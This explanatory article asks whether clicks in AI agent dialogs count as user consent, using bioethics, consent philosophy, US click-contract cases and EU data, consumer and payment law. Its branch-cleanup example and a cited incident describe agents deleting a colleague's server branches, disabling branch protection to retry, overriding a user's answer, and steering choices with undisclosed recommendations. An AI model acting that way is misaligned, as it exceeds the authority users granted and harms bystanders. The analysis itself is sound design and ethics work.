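# Whether interface clicks count as user consent for actions taken by AI agents

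## What happens when an AI agent asks and a person clicks?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Agents often stop mid-task to ask the user something, and the user can answer with a selection, which is a click, tap or keypress that picks one of the answers on the screen. Whether a selection counts as consent to what the agent does next is a question for ethics, law, interface design and AI safety. Consent here means a person's act of permitting something that another would otherwise not be allowed to do to or for them. Authorisation is a broader term for an agent's permission to take an action, which can come from a person's yes, a saved setting or a company policy. Every permission has a scope, the set of actions, targets and consequences it covers, and a single click seldom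 specifies that scope.

An AI agent combines a language model, which produces text, with a harness, the software that shows prompts to the user, passes answers back to the model, and runs or blocks actions. To delete a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to perform one action. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract: the model never runs anything on its own, and other software carries out the operation and returns the outcome (the tool result) to the conversation. The harness can therefore pause after the request and ask someone before the operation runs.

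### Four kinds of prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses four kinds of prompt that matter for consent. They can look similar on screen, but saying yes to each has a different effect.

| Prompt | Who writes the text | What the user sees | What a yes releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The model writes the action and often a short description; the harness writes the answers | One proposed action, to allow or refuse | That action, once |
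| Multiple-choice question | The model writes the question, the options and their descriptions | A short list of ways to proceed | No action directly: the chosen label goes back to the model |
| Plan approval | The model writes the plan; the harness writes the answers | A written plan of several steps | The start of the work, under the level of supervision that the answer names |
| Standing permission | The harness derives a rule from the action the model proposed | An extra answer, such as "don't ask again" | Every later action that fits the rule |

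Anthropic's documentation reproduces a typical Claude Code permission prompt for the command `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. The dialog shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" "Yes" runs the command. "No" blocks it, and if the user adds no comment, the agent stops there. The user can attach a comment to either answer, but after a "yes", the model receives the comment, such as "yes, but leave the server alone", only once the command has run.

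The command that runs may also differ from the one the user saw. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same software, an application can change a command after the user approves it, for instance to confine it to a safe folder. The model does not learn of the change. The guide recommends doing this to narrow access, which seems reasonable, but a careless developer could use the same mechanism to widen it.

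The `npm test` dialog also offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", which grants a standing permission. The asterisk stands for any further text. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code saves such a rule permanently for the project when it covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), whereas a similar answer about editing files lapses at the end of the session. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' published design guidance, proposes letting the user choose from three durations: this time, this chat, or always. Rules also vary in how much they match. A rule for `git log *` covers one harmless command that displays a project's history, while `git *` covers every command in Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code, including commands that delete things. To limit surprises,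 Anthropic has Claude Code offer "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

Plan approval covers a larger unit of work. In plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a plan, and Claude Code normally blocks edits to the source files until the user accepts it. The user can edit the plan in a text editor before accepting it. Anthropic lists three usual answers: "Yes, and use auto mode", "Yes, manually approve edits" and "No, keep planning". Both "yes" options accept the same plan, but they allow very different amounts of unsupervised work. With manual approval, the user sees each edit before it happens. In auto mode, a second model does most of the checking in place of the user, allowing or blocking actions, and most edits inside the project folder skip even that check. The harness would not stop an edit to a file that the plan never named.

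Automated review has changed which of these prompts people see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer, from 14 August 2026. However, multiple-choice questions are among the few tool calls that no mode approves automatically, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode pushes the model to ask fewer of these questions, but a person must answer any it does ask, and in some sessions that answer may be the user's only click.

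### One question, from the model to the user and back

Claude Code asks multiple-choice questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which was built to make answering faster. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, the model could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take needlessly long. The developers first attached questions to the plan, which confused the model because an answer might contradict the plan. Next they had the model write questions in a fixed text format for the harness to turn into a menu, but the model added stray sentences or dropped options. The third attempt was AskUserQuestion, a separate tool that opens a dialog and blocks the agent's work until the user answers.

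That history is about elicitation, or drawing out what a user wants, not permission. Still, Anthropic now describes the tool as being for "a decision or a clarification", and a decision can have consequences that a clarification doesn't. OpenClaw, another agent, has its own question tool, which it can use to hand a manual step over to the user. Its makers are more explicit about this use. They say it is "not another approval prompt" and that the agent should use the approval dialog where one already exists.

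In a hypothetical case, a programmer asks an AI agent to "clean up old branches". A Git branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies of it can exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server the team shares. Many teams delete a branch after merging its changes into the main version. The request doesn't specify which branches are old, where they are, or whether cleaning up means deleting.

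The model could proceed in several ways, so it writes a call to AskUserQuestion. One call can hold up to four questions. Each has the text of the question, a header of at most 12 characters, two to four options, and a setting that determines whether the user may pick more than one. Each option has a label and a description. Suppose the model writes "How should I clean up the branches?" and offers these options:

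- "Delete merged branches (Recommended)", with the description "Removes branches whose changes are already in the main version"
- "Delete branches older than 90 days", with the description "Removes branches with no recent changes"
- "Only list them", with the description "Shows the old branches and deletes nothing"

The model writes all of this wording, including the recommendation. An application built on the tool displays the questions and returns the selections, but Anthropic does not let it add its own questions.

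The harness now pauses the agent and displays the list. The user presses 1. The sample program that accompanies the guide looks up the first option and replaces the digit with that option's label. Tzolov's (2026) version of the tool in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)*, which works with models from several companies, makes the same substitution. The harness then returns a record to the model that contains the original list of questions and pairs the text of the question with the label "Delete merged branches (Recommended)". The model receives its own phrase as the user's answer, though the user only picked it from three options.

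Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, follows much the same pattern. Its *Ask User Tool* specifies two to four options, each with a label of one to five words and a brief explanation. Labels that short leave little room for an action's target or consequences, so those details would have to appear in the explanation, if they appear at all. The tool can also present a yes-or-no question, which a user could easily take for a permission prompt.

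When a user approves a permission prompt, the harness runs the stated command. When a user picks an option from a list, the harness only passes the choice to the model, which then generates its next tool calls. If the programmer has chosen to review every action, the command that deletes the branches still brings up a separate permission prompt showing the exact command. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces permission rules, and that instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows. The selection may therefore be the user's clearest statement about deleting the branches, even though it does not give the harness permission to run any command.

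A typed message reaches the model in a different form from a click. Anthropic explains that in its API, a tool result arrives in a message with the user role, but in its own type of block. Text that the user types goes in an ordinary text block, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows both blocks in one message. The contents of files and web pages also come back as tool results, so the block type alone doesn't show that a person made a choice. The model has to infer that from the tool it called.

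The other difference is who chose the words. In a free-text instruction, the user decides what to mention and what to rule out. The instruction may still be imprecise ("clean up old branches" is the user's own phrase, and it is vaguer than any of the three options), but any limits in it come from the user. The AskUserQuestion dialog also accepts typed answers in an "Other" row, where the programmer could have typed "only mine, and only on this machine". Anthropic relays these answers in neutral wording so that the model follows what the user wrote, including a request to wait or to explain first.

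### What the click covered

Suppose an earlier "don't ask again" choice saved a rule for `git *`, so no permission prompt appears when an agent deletes 14 merged branches on a programmer's machine and 23 on a shared server. Six of the branches on the server belong to a colleague.

The user chose a "Delete" option, and the agent deleted only merged branches, which matched the label. Read literally, the label also covered branches on the server, because it didn't specify local ones. But the option didn't mention the server, the number of branches, or anyone else's work, and the user may have been thinking of the dozen or so names on their own screen. The agent could have listed the branches before asking and put "37 branches, 23 of them on the shared server" in the description. The saved rule explains why the harness allowed the commands, but it doesn't settle whether the user consented, because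 someone who once got tired of approving Git commands was unlikely to be thinking of a colleague's branches.

Anthropic describes a similar real incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. Anthropic concluded that an automated reviewer should block such an action because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches. The agent in that incident did not ask a multiple-choice question, whereas the user in the invented case was asked one and chose deleting over only listing. That choice may supply what the typed request lacked, or it may show only which action the user wanted and leave the questions about the server and the colleague unresolved.

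Three questions run together in a case like this, and they can have different answers.

A selection may be a deliberate decision, a slip of the finger, or a reflex after twenty similar dialogs. The fact that the programmer pressed 1 is good evidence that they meant to pick something, but weaker evidence that they had read all three options.

Even a deliberate choice does not settle which actions the person agreed to. The programmer may have weighed the options carefully and still have agreed only to deletions on their own machine.

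Permission lets an agent proceed but doesn't oblige it to. Even if the programmer's choice did extend to the server, the agent might find a colleague's name on six of the branches halfway through the work, and it could then stop and ask again. If the programmer had instead picked "Only list them", an agent that went on to delete branches because they were plainly obsolete would be overriding an answer to its own question.

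## What does informed consent require of a choice?

Doctors and medical researchers often ask people to agree to things they only partly understand, and bioethics has a detailed account of when that agreement counts as consent. According to Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". The programmer who pressed 1 agreed to "Delete merged branches". The programmer never saw the description "Delete six of a colleague's branches from the shared server", which covers part of the same work.

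Medicine is an imperfect model here. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, say that the term "informed consent" has historically been used in medicine and research, while for contracts and leases people use terms like "express written consent". They accept, though, that the concept could cover any substantially autonomous authorisation. Their account of authorising also applies well to software that acts for someone.

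### The click against the five elements

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself, which Faden and Beauchamp analyse as authorisation.

The option in the branch case disclosed little, leaving out the number of branches, the server and the colleague. Eyal lists three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. A reasonable programmer would want to know that the deletion reached a server other people use. Still, Faden and Beauchamp argue that disclosure is not strictly necessary, because a physician undergoing a familiar procedure can give informed consent without anyone explaining it. If the programmer had listed the server's branches a minute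 earlier, the short description would have mattered much less.

Disclosure also does not guarantee understanding. Eyal notes that many participants in drug trials do not understand that they might not receive the treatment being studied, even after a plain explanation. The philosophical paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent person who chooses voluntarily must still understand what she is authorising. The programmer could have understood every word of the label and still thought only of the branches on their own machine.

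Informed consent requires a voluntary choice. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) define coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion as appealing openly to their deliberation, and manipulation as covertly undermining it. The dialog held up the agent's work until the programmer answered, but it was not coercive, because "Only list them" and the typed "Other" row were acceptable alternatives. The "(Recommended)" tag looks like persuasion because it was plainly visible, and Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* includes a recommendation among its seven elements of consent. But the tag came with no reason that the programmer could weigh. If the agent had recommended deletion only because it would finish the task sooner, and had not disclosed that, the tag would have been closer to manipulation.

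Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, and it comes in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp suggest that an experienced surgeon is probably better able to decide about having an operation than a frightened young soldier. They describe competence as a gatekeeper because it identifies the people it is appropriate to ask for consent. Someone who uses Git every day can judge a question about merged branches better than someone whose agent installed Git for them last week, but the harness shows both the same options.

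The click looks weakest as authorisation. According to Faden and Beauchamp, a patient who merely goes along with a doctor's order assents to it but does not authorise it, just as a schoolchild does not authorise a punishment by submitting to it. To authorise something, a person must understand that they are taking responsibility for it and giving someone else the authority to do it. The programmer may not have understood that the click did this. A user who expects a permission prompt before anything irreversible happens could reasonably treat a multiple-choice question about how to proceed as a question about preferences. The saved `git *` rule had removed that later prompt, so the agent deleted 37 branches based on what may have been only a preference.

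### Autonomous authorisation and effective consent

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people use "informed consent" in two different senses. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the second, it is effective consent, which means any consent that satisfies the rules of the relevant institution.

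Autonomous authorisation and legally effective consent can each occur without the other. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information in it, even if the patient did not. In their example of the reverse, nineteen-year-old Carol decides after careful discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her authorisation is autonomous but not legally effective, because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at 21.

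The `git *` rule gave the agent something like effective consent for every deletion, because the harness allowed each one whether or not the programmer understood what would happen. The click on "Delete merged branches" could also count as effective consent if an employer's policy treated any answer on the screen as approval. In a case parallel to Carol's, a programmer might know exactly which 37 branches would be deleted and want them all gone, while company policy required a second person to approve deletions on the server.

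Institutions have good reason to rely on rules, since it is easier to check whether someone followed a procedure than whether a patient understood. But Faden and Beauchamp judge the rules themselves by whether they lead to autonomous authorisation. In their view, other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that are not autonomous. They set no required success rate and accept that institutions must also weigh cost and efficiency. A saved rule that covered only harmless display commands would let through fewer ill-considered deletions than `git *` does, but it would also produce more prompts, which could make each answer less considered.

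### Is consent a state of mind or something a person does?

Suppose the programmer would have been glad for the agent to delete the colleague's branches too, but never typed or pressed anything to say so. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent would have had consent to delete them.

Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. Heidi Hurd describes the mental state as an intention that the act take place, and Peter Westen describes it as acquiescence in the act, but all three defend their shared position in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that the position is appealing because consent matters for the control it gives people over their own moral boundaries, and they have more control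 if they can waive a right simply by deciding to.

*Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) argues instead that consent always requires outward behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) retells one of Dougherty's cases, in which a car owner is privately willing to let others use their property but has never expressed this. A stranger who breaks in and takes the car for a drive still acts without the owner's consent.

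Alexander, Hurd and Westen objected that, on Dougherty's view, someone who correctly believes that another person is willing is as culpable as someone who knowingly acts against another's will. Dougherty replied that both may act impermissibly while one acts far worse, just as murder is far worse than stealing a pear although both are wrong. That seems to answer the objection, but it gives no independent reason to think that consent requires behaviour. Other positions fall outside this dispute. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016), for example, rejects the views that consent is a mental act, a mental act plus behaviour that signals it, or a performance like promising.

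If consent is a state of mind, pressing 1 is evidence of consent, and other evidence can outweigh it. If consent requires behaviour, pressing 1 can be part of the consent itself. An agent that deletes branches because it guessed, correctly, that the user wanted them deleted is open to criticism on either view. Alexander allows that acting without evidence of consent can affect someone's culpability, even when the consent exists.

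### What fixes the scope of a click

Even if the programmer consented to something, it is unclear whether that consent covered the colleague's six branches. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) treats this as a separate question, with three main answers. Woodard illustrates it with a friend who has permission to stay in someone's summer house, and asks whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog.

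On the mental account, consent covers whatever the person intends to permit. On the successful communication account, the other party must also correctly recognise that intention. Dougherty prefers an evidential account, which has three conditions that must hold at the time of the act. The person must have consented and not withdrawn the consent. The evidence available to the other party must sufficiently support the view that the person meant the consent to apply to this act. The evidence the other party would have after meeting any duty to investigate must also sufficiently support that view. How much support is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

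Dougherty's main argument against relying on intentions rests on cases of mistake. In Woodard's version of one such case, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the guest owns a Labrador. The host has still consented to the Labrador, even if they privately wanted no Labradors, because the public meaning of the invitation overrides the host's private intention.

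The three accounts give different results for the colleague's six branches, depending on what the programmer had in mind:

| Account | If the programmer meant only their own machine | If the programmer meant every merged branch anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Outside the consent | Inside |
| Successful communication | Outside | Inside, if the agent recognised that intention |
| Evidential | Probably outside | Probably outside until the agent checks |

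On the evidential account, whether the user consented depends on what the agent could find out. The label literally fits the six branches, but they carried a colleague's name, the original request was vague, and the deletion was hard to undo. Asking one more question would have taken little effort. The 14 branches on the programmer's own machine are clearly covered, because the label and the request both point to them. The other 17 branches on the server are harder to classify. They did not belong to the colleague, but nothing in the option suggested that the agent would touch the server.

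The evidence would be different if the option had read "37 branches, 23 of them on the shared server and 6 belonging to a colleague". A programmer who chose it while thinking only of their own machine would be in the same position as the host with the Labrador. An agent therefore has a good reason to write specific options, but specific options also put the risk of careless reading on the user. That risk may be slightly smaller on Dougherty's account, where no single source of evidence is decisive. If the agent's developers know that people often press 1 without reading, pressing 1 is weaker evidence of what a user meant.

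The programmer may have consented to the deletion without being entitled to permit it. In Faden and Beauchamp's analysis, a person who authorises something passes on whatever right, power or control they already have. If the team lets any member delete merged branches, the programmer can pass that permission to the agent. Otherwise, the deletion may wrong the colleague even though the programmer fully consented to it. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same problem about bystanders, who may be affected by the actions of an agent they have never dealt with.

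Ichikawa thinks Dougherty conflates whether someone consented with whether the other party took enough care to find out. On Dougherty's view, new evidence can bring an act within someone's consent even if that person does nothing further. If, after the click, the agent found old messages in which the programmer said they always tidy the server for everyone, the consent would then cover more. Ichikawa finds this strange and proposes a separate duty to check. On Ichikawa's view, if the programmer meant every merged branch, the agent had consent but was careless not to make sure.

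On both views, the agent should ask before deleting the six branches. If it doesn't, it has exceeded the user's consent on Dougherty's view, but on Ichikawa's it may only have been careless. Woodard objects to Dougherty's principle on more practical grounds. Applying it means weighing conventions, context, history and stakes, and deciding what each side must reasonably accept as evidence. That is a lot for a person or an agent to work out in the middle of a task, and the two sides may disagree about the result.

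### Consent as a waiver

Even with better evidence, a prompt would have to leave some things out. Eyal observes that no patient could be "fully informed" if that meant knowing every fact, and that forms listing every serious risk can become so long that people understand less. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill object to the ideal of full and specific disclosure on similar grounds and propose treating consent as a waiver. People ordinarily expect others not to cut them open or take their property. Consent sets aside a particular expectation of this kind for a particular purpose and leaves the others in place.

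This makes a short prompt easier to defend. "Delete merged branches" doesn't need to list every command, as long as it makes clear which expectation the programmer is setting aside, which here might be that nobody will delete their finished work. The programmer can still expect the agent to leave a colleague's branches alone, because the option didn't mention them. A prompt is too short when it leaves out the expectation that the agent is about to breach.

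Manson and O'Neill also ask for less disclosure up front. According to Eyal, they argue that trust and the deterrence of abuse require only that patients can easily get the relevant information if they suspect abuse. For an agent, this could mean showing a short option with the full list of branches one click away. Eyal sees a problem with basing consent on the prevention of abuse, because a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain it again, even if nobody has deceived or exploited the patient. Likewise, an agent that has reason to think the user is picturing a dozen local branches should mention the server rather than rely on the user to open the list.

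A short prompt can also cover a long task if the user knowingly delegates the details. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make all treatment decisions. Eyal cites philosophers who think consent can remain valid when people know they understand little and choose to go ahead anyway. A user who accepts a ten-step plan without understanding every step may therefore genuinely consent to a broad delegation, provided they realise that it is broad.

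### Renewing consent as the work changes

Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, argue that existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event, whereas an agent may retry, fall back on another method or pass work to other agents. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant shares the user's address with a first provider. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address. Similarly, in the branch example, if the server blocked the deletion of a protected branch, the agent might switch off the protection and try again, which would go well beyond what the user's chosen option described.

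Withdrawing consent is difficult too. According to Jenkins and colleagues, a user may revoke consent partway through a task while another agent carries on as if the consent still applied. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that keep long-term memories of a person's life, argues that users should be able to pause, revoke or reverse what an agent does, and that these controls must be "practical rather than symbolic". A stop button is of little practical use after an agent has done something that can't be undone.

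Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking users about every step would produce the habituation familiar from cookie banners. They suggest that an agent might instead ask only when it departs from the expected path, but they leave open where to set the threshold. These are expert judgements rather than test results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, makes a compatible recommendation: permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and should keep boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. In the branch case, the `git *` permission determined what the agent could do, while only the request to "clean up old branches" and the selection indicated what the programmer wanted.

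Dougherty's account supports asking again because the relevant evidence includes what the agent has when it acts, not only what it had when the user clicked. If the colleague's name first appears halfway through the deletions, the agent has new evidence about what the programmer meant, and the earlier click may no longer be enough.

A change in the agent could be another reason to ask the user again. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a system for recording an agent's consent to the policies of the services it uses. It calls for fresh consent when the policy, the agent's capabilities or the person behind the agent changes. The comparison with a user's click is loose because the agent gives the consent in that system, but the point about capabilities applies well to a standing permission such as `git *`. A user might have saved that rule when the agent mostly read project histories, and a later model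 could use it to reorganise the team's server.

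## When does the law treat a click as agreement?

Courts and regulators have no single test for whether a click counts as agreement. A click can form a contract without being valid consent to the use of personal data, and a click that validly orders a hotel room may not authorise the payment for it. Lawmakers and judges developed most of the rules on clicks for websites, where a person deals directly with a company. An AI agent often acts between the two, so many of the rules apply only by analogy to the prompts it shows the user.

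### Contracts: notice and assent

Many American cases about clicks concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company argues that the customer accepted its terms online, and the customer denies it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program by clicking a "Download" button. The page mentioned the licence terms only further down, out of sight unless users scrolled. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that these users had chosen to download the program but had not agreed to the terms, because nothing they could see connected the click with a contract.

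The same court reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Spencer Meyer had opened an Uber account on his phone by pressing "Register". Text below the button said that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service, which were linked in blue. The screen was uncluttered, and he could see all of it without scrolling. Meyer said he did not recall noticing the link, but the court held that he had agreed because a reasonably prudent smartphone user would have noticed it.

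In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set out a two-part test for cases where the customer did not actually know of the terms. The company must have given reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the customer must have done something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed assent. The websites in *Berman* failed both parts. The line "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" was in tiny grey type, and nothing told visitors that pressing the "Continue" button meant accepting the terms. The court said that one sentence explaining this would have fixed the second problem.

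Butler, White and colleagues (2026), in *From Click to Contract*, find the same rule in recent decisions from four federal appeals courts. The disagreements are about how it applies to particular screens. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) that courts routinely enforce "clickwrap", where the user clicks to accept terms the site presents, and consistently refuse to enforce "browsewrap", where the site treats mere browsing as acceptance. Most of the difficult cases fall between the two, where the site states in a line of text that some other step, such as signing up, also counts as agreement.

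Katherine Chabolla clicked through several screens to buy a discounted trial of a gym subscription. The first screen said that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing to the terms, but this notice was in the smallest type on the page, and the court held that it was not conspicuous enough. The second screen said "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use" above a "Continue" button, and the third said "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a "Redeem now" button. The majority held that even if Chabolla had adequate notice on these two screens, she never unambiguously agreed. *That's a Wrap*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the wording of the notice did not match the wording of the button. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, arguing that Chabolla had received three conspicuous notices and assented three times.

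Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares three rulings from 2026, two by appeals courts and one by a district court in Pennsylvania:

| Ruling | What the user pressed | What the notice looked like | Did the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (Eleventh Circuit) | A large red subscription button | Small grey text below, surrounded by other notices, stating that subscribing meant agreeing | No |
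| *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (Sixth Circuit) | "Calculate", then "Calculate your FREE results" | Text directly below each button, stating that clicking meant consenting to the terms | Yes |
| *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (district court), 2019 screen | "Continue" | A link to the terms, without saying what would count as accepting them | No |
| *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, 2025 screen | "I agree" | The terms themselves, with a statement that clicking accepted them | Yes |

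These differences can be very small. The Sixth Circuit called conspicuousness a "close" question in *Dahdah*, and the Eleventh Circuit was divided in *Tejon*. Judge Bybee had warned that minor differences between websites would produce opposite results. In a later case, *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, a district court held that another customer had accepted the same company's terms on different screens, according to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* on Eric Goldman's blog. The Ninth Circuit has also reached different results. It found no agreement in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. Four months later, in *Massel v. SuccessfulMatch*, it reversed a lower court that had refused to find an agreement, according to *The Ninth Circuit’s Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025), also on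 Goldman's blog.

These cases all concern a company's standard terms, while an agent's prompt usually concerns a task, but their reasoning still helps with the programmer who picked "Delete merged branches". Courts look at what a reasonable person would have noticed, so a user cannot escape an agreement simply by saying that they clicked without reading. This test is close to Dougherty's evidential account of consent. But a click only counts as agreement to what the screen connected with it. A permission prompt that shows `npm test` with the question "Do you want to proceed?" easily meets that requirement. The multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of agreement because it did not state that choosing an option would start the deletion. Adding a sentence to the option's description to say this would bring it much closer to *Meyer*.

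The company also has to prove what happened. Proskauer advises businesses to keep time-stamped screenshots of each version of a page and logs of what users did. The court in *Dahdah* relied on records of the customer's visits. For an agent, a useful record would include the question, every option with its description, and the state of any saved rules at the time. If the log held only the label the user chose, the company would find it hard to show what the user had understood.

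### Personal data: a specific and active choice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard for personal data. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication, by a statement or clear affirmative action, that a person agrees to the processing of their personal data. Recital 32, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, accepts ticking a box on a website as such an action but rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity.

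The EU's Court of Justice applied these requirements in *Planet49* (2019). A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place cookies, small files used here to track people's browsing for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. There was no objective way to tell whether someone who did nothing had agreed, because they might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies, because consent has to be specific. In *Meyer*, by contrast, one press of "Register" both opened an account and accepted a set of terms.

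Article 7 also requires the organisation using the data to be able to show that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a written declaration that also covers other matters, it must keep the request clearly distinguishable from them and use plain language. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. When regulators and courts judge whether someone consented freely, they must take account of whether a company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service didn't need.

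An agent that asks "Share your contact details with booking sites?" cannot treat a minute without an answer as a yes, because silence is not consent. A highlighted recommendation is less of a problem if the user still has to pick it. Clicking "Yes, and don't ask again" is plainly an affirmative action, but it would be hard to treat as specific consent if it covered any personal data, any recipient and any purpose. Under the GDPR, people consent to the use of their own data, so a user who lets an agent search a shared mailbox cannot consent on behalf of everyone who wrote to it.

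Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR. A restaurant that needs a customer's name to hold a table can rely on the booking as its legal ground, so the GDPR does not require a prompt before every disclosure. If an agent has given the user's address to a booking provider that turned out to be no use, as in the example from Jenkins and colleagues, withdrawing the agent's permission would not automatically erase the address, but the user may be able to have the provider erase it.

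### Purchases and payments: the words and the amount

EU consumer law regulates the text on the button. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011), a trader who sells online must show the main features of the purchase and the total price directly before the consumer orders. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If the trader breaks this rule, the contract does not bind the consumer.

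The Court of Justice read the rule strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A guest had reserved four hotel rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button that said "complete booking", but did not turn up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The court held that a judge deciding whether the label was clear enough must look only at the words on the button. An American court applying *Berman* would have considered the text around the button as well.

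Agents complicate this rule. Suppose a user picks "Book the hotel near the station" in an agent's dialog, and the agent then presses a correctly labelled button on the hotel's website. The user never sees the label. The directive requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they will have to pay, but it does not address software that presses the button for them. An agent could preserve the purpose of the rule by including the warning in the option it shows the user, for example "Book this room and pay €180".

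Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required traders to offer an online withdrawal function wherever consumers have a right to withdraw from a contract they made through a website or app. The consumer chooses to withdraw and then confirms the choice. For many online purchases, the right lasts 14 days, which gives some protection against a careless click. Exceptions include some bookings for specific dates, such as hotel rooms.

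The rules for payments are more exact. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. For most online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity using at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. Article 97 requires this check to link the payment to a specific amount and payee. In practice, the payer sees both, and the bank's system generates a code valid only for that combination.

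An agent's "Buy the cheaper flight" option doesn't include the price or the seller, so clicking it could not serve as this kind of authentication. If the user approved a €140 fare and it rose to €165 before the agent paid, the user would have to authenticate again. Some developers propose signed payment mandates for agents, which similarly link a permission to its terms.

Payment law allows standing permissions, within limits. The detailed rules let banks skip the full check for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check total more than €100 or number more than five. Banks may also skip it for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for payees that the customer has put on a trusted list. A saved rule like `git *` has no comparable limits. Under Article 72 of the directive, a record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily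 enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. The equivalent for an agent would be to treat a logged click as evidence of authorisation, but not as conclusive evidence.

### Mistaken clicks and electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Its term for software that acts without a person reviewing each step is "electronic agent", and the definition is broad enough to cover a simple ordering system as well as an AI agent.

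Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by taking an action that they are free to refuse and that they know, or have reason to know, will cause the agent to complete the transaction. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. Other law still determines the terms of the contract and whether a particular purchase was within what the user had permitted.

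Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the resulting electronic record if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. To do so, they must also promptly tell the other side, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. A company cannot remove this right through its terms.

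Suppose an office manager wants one box of printer paper, and a dialog offers "1 box" and "10 boxes (Recommended)". She picks the second option by mistake. If the dialog belongs to the supplier's shopping assistant, and the assistant places the order immediately, section 10 fits well. She can cancel by telling the supplier promptly and sending the paper back unopened. She might also argue under section 14 that she had no reason to know her answer would complete a purchase. If the assistant had first shown "10 boxes, $420: confirm or go back", she would probably lose the right to cancel under section 10, because she had a chance to correct the mistake.

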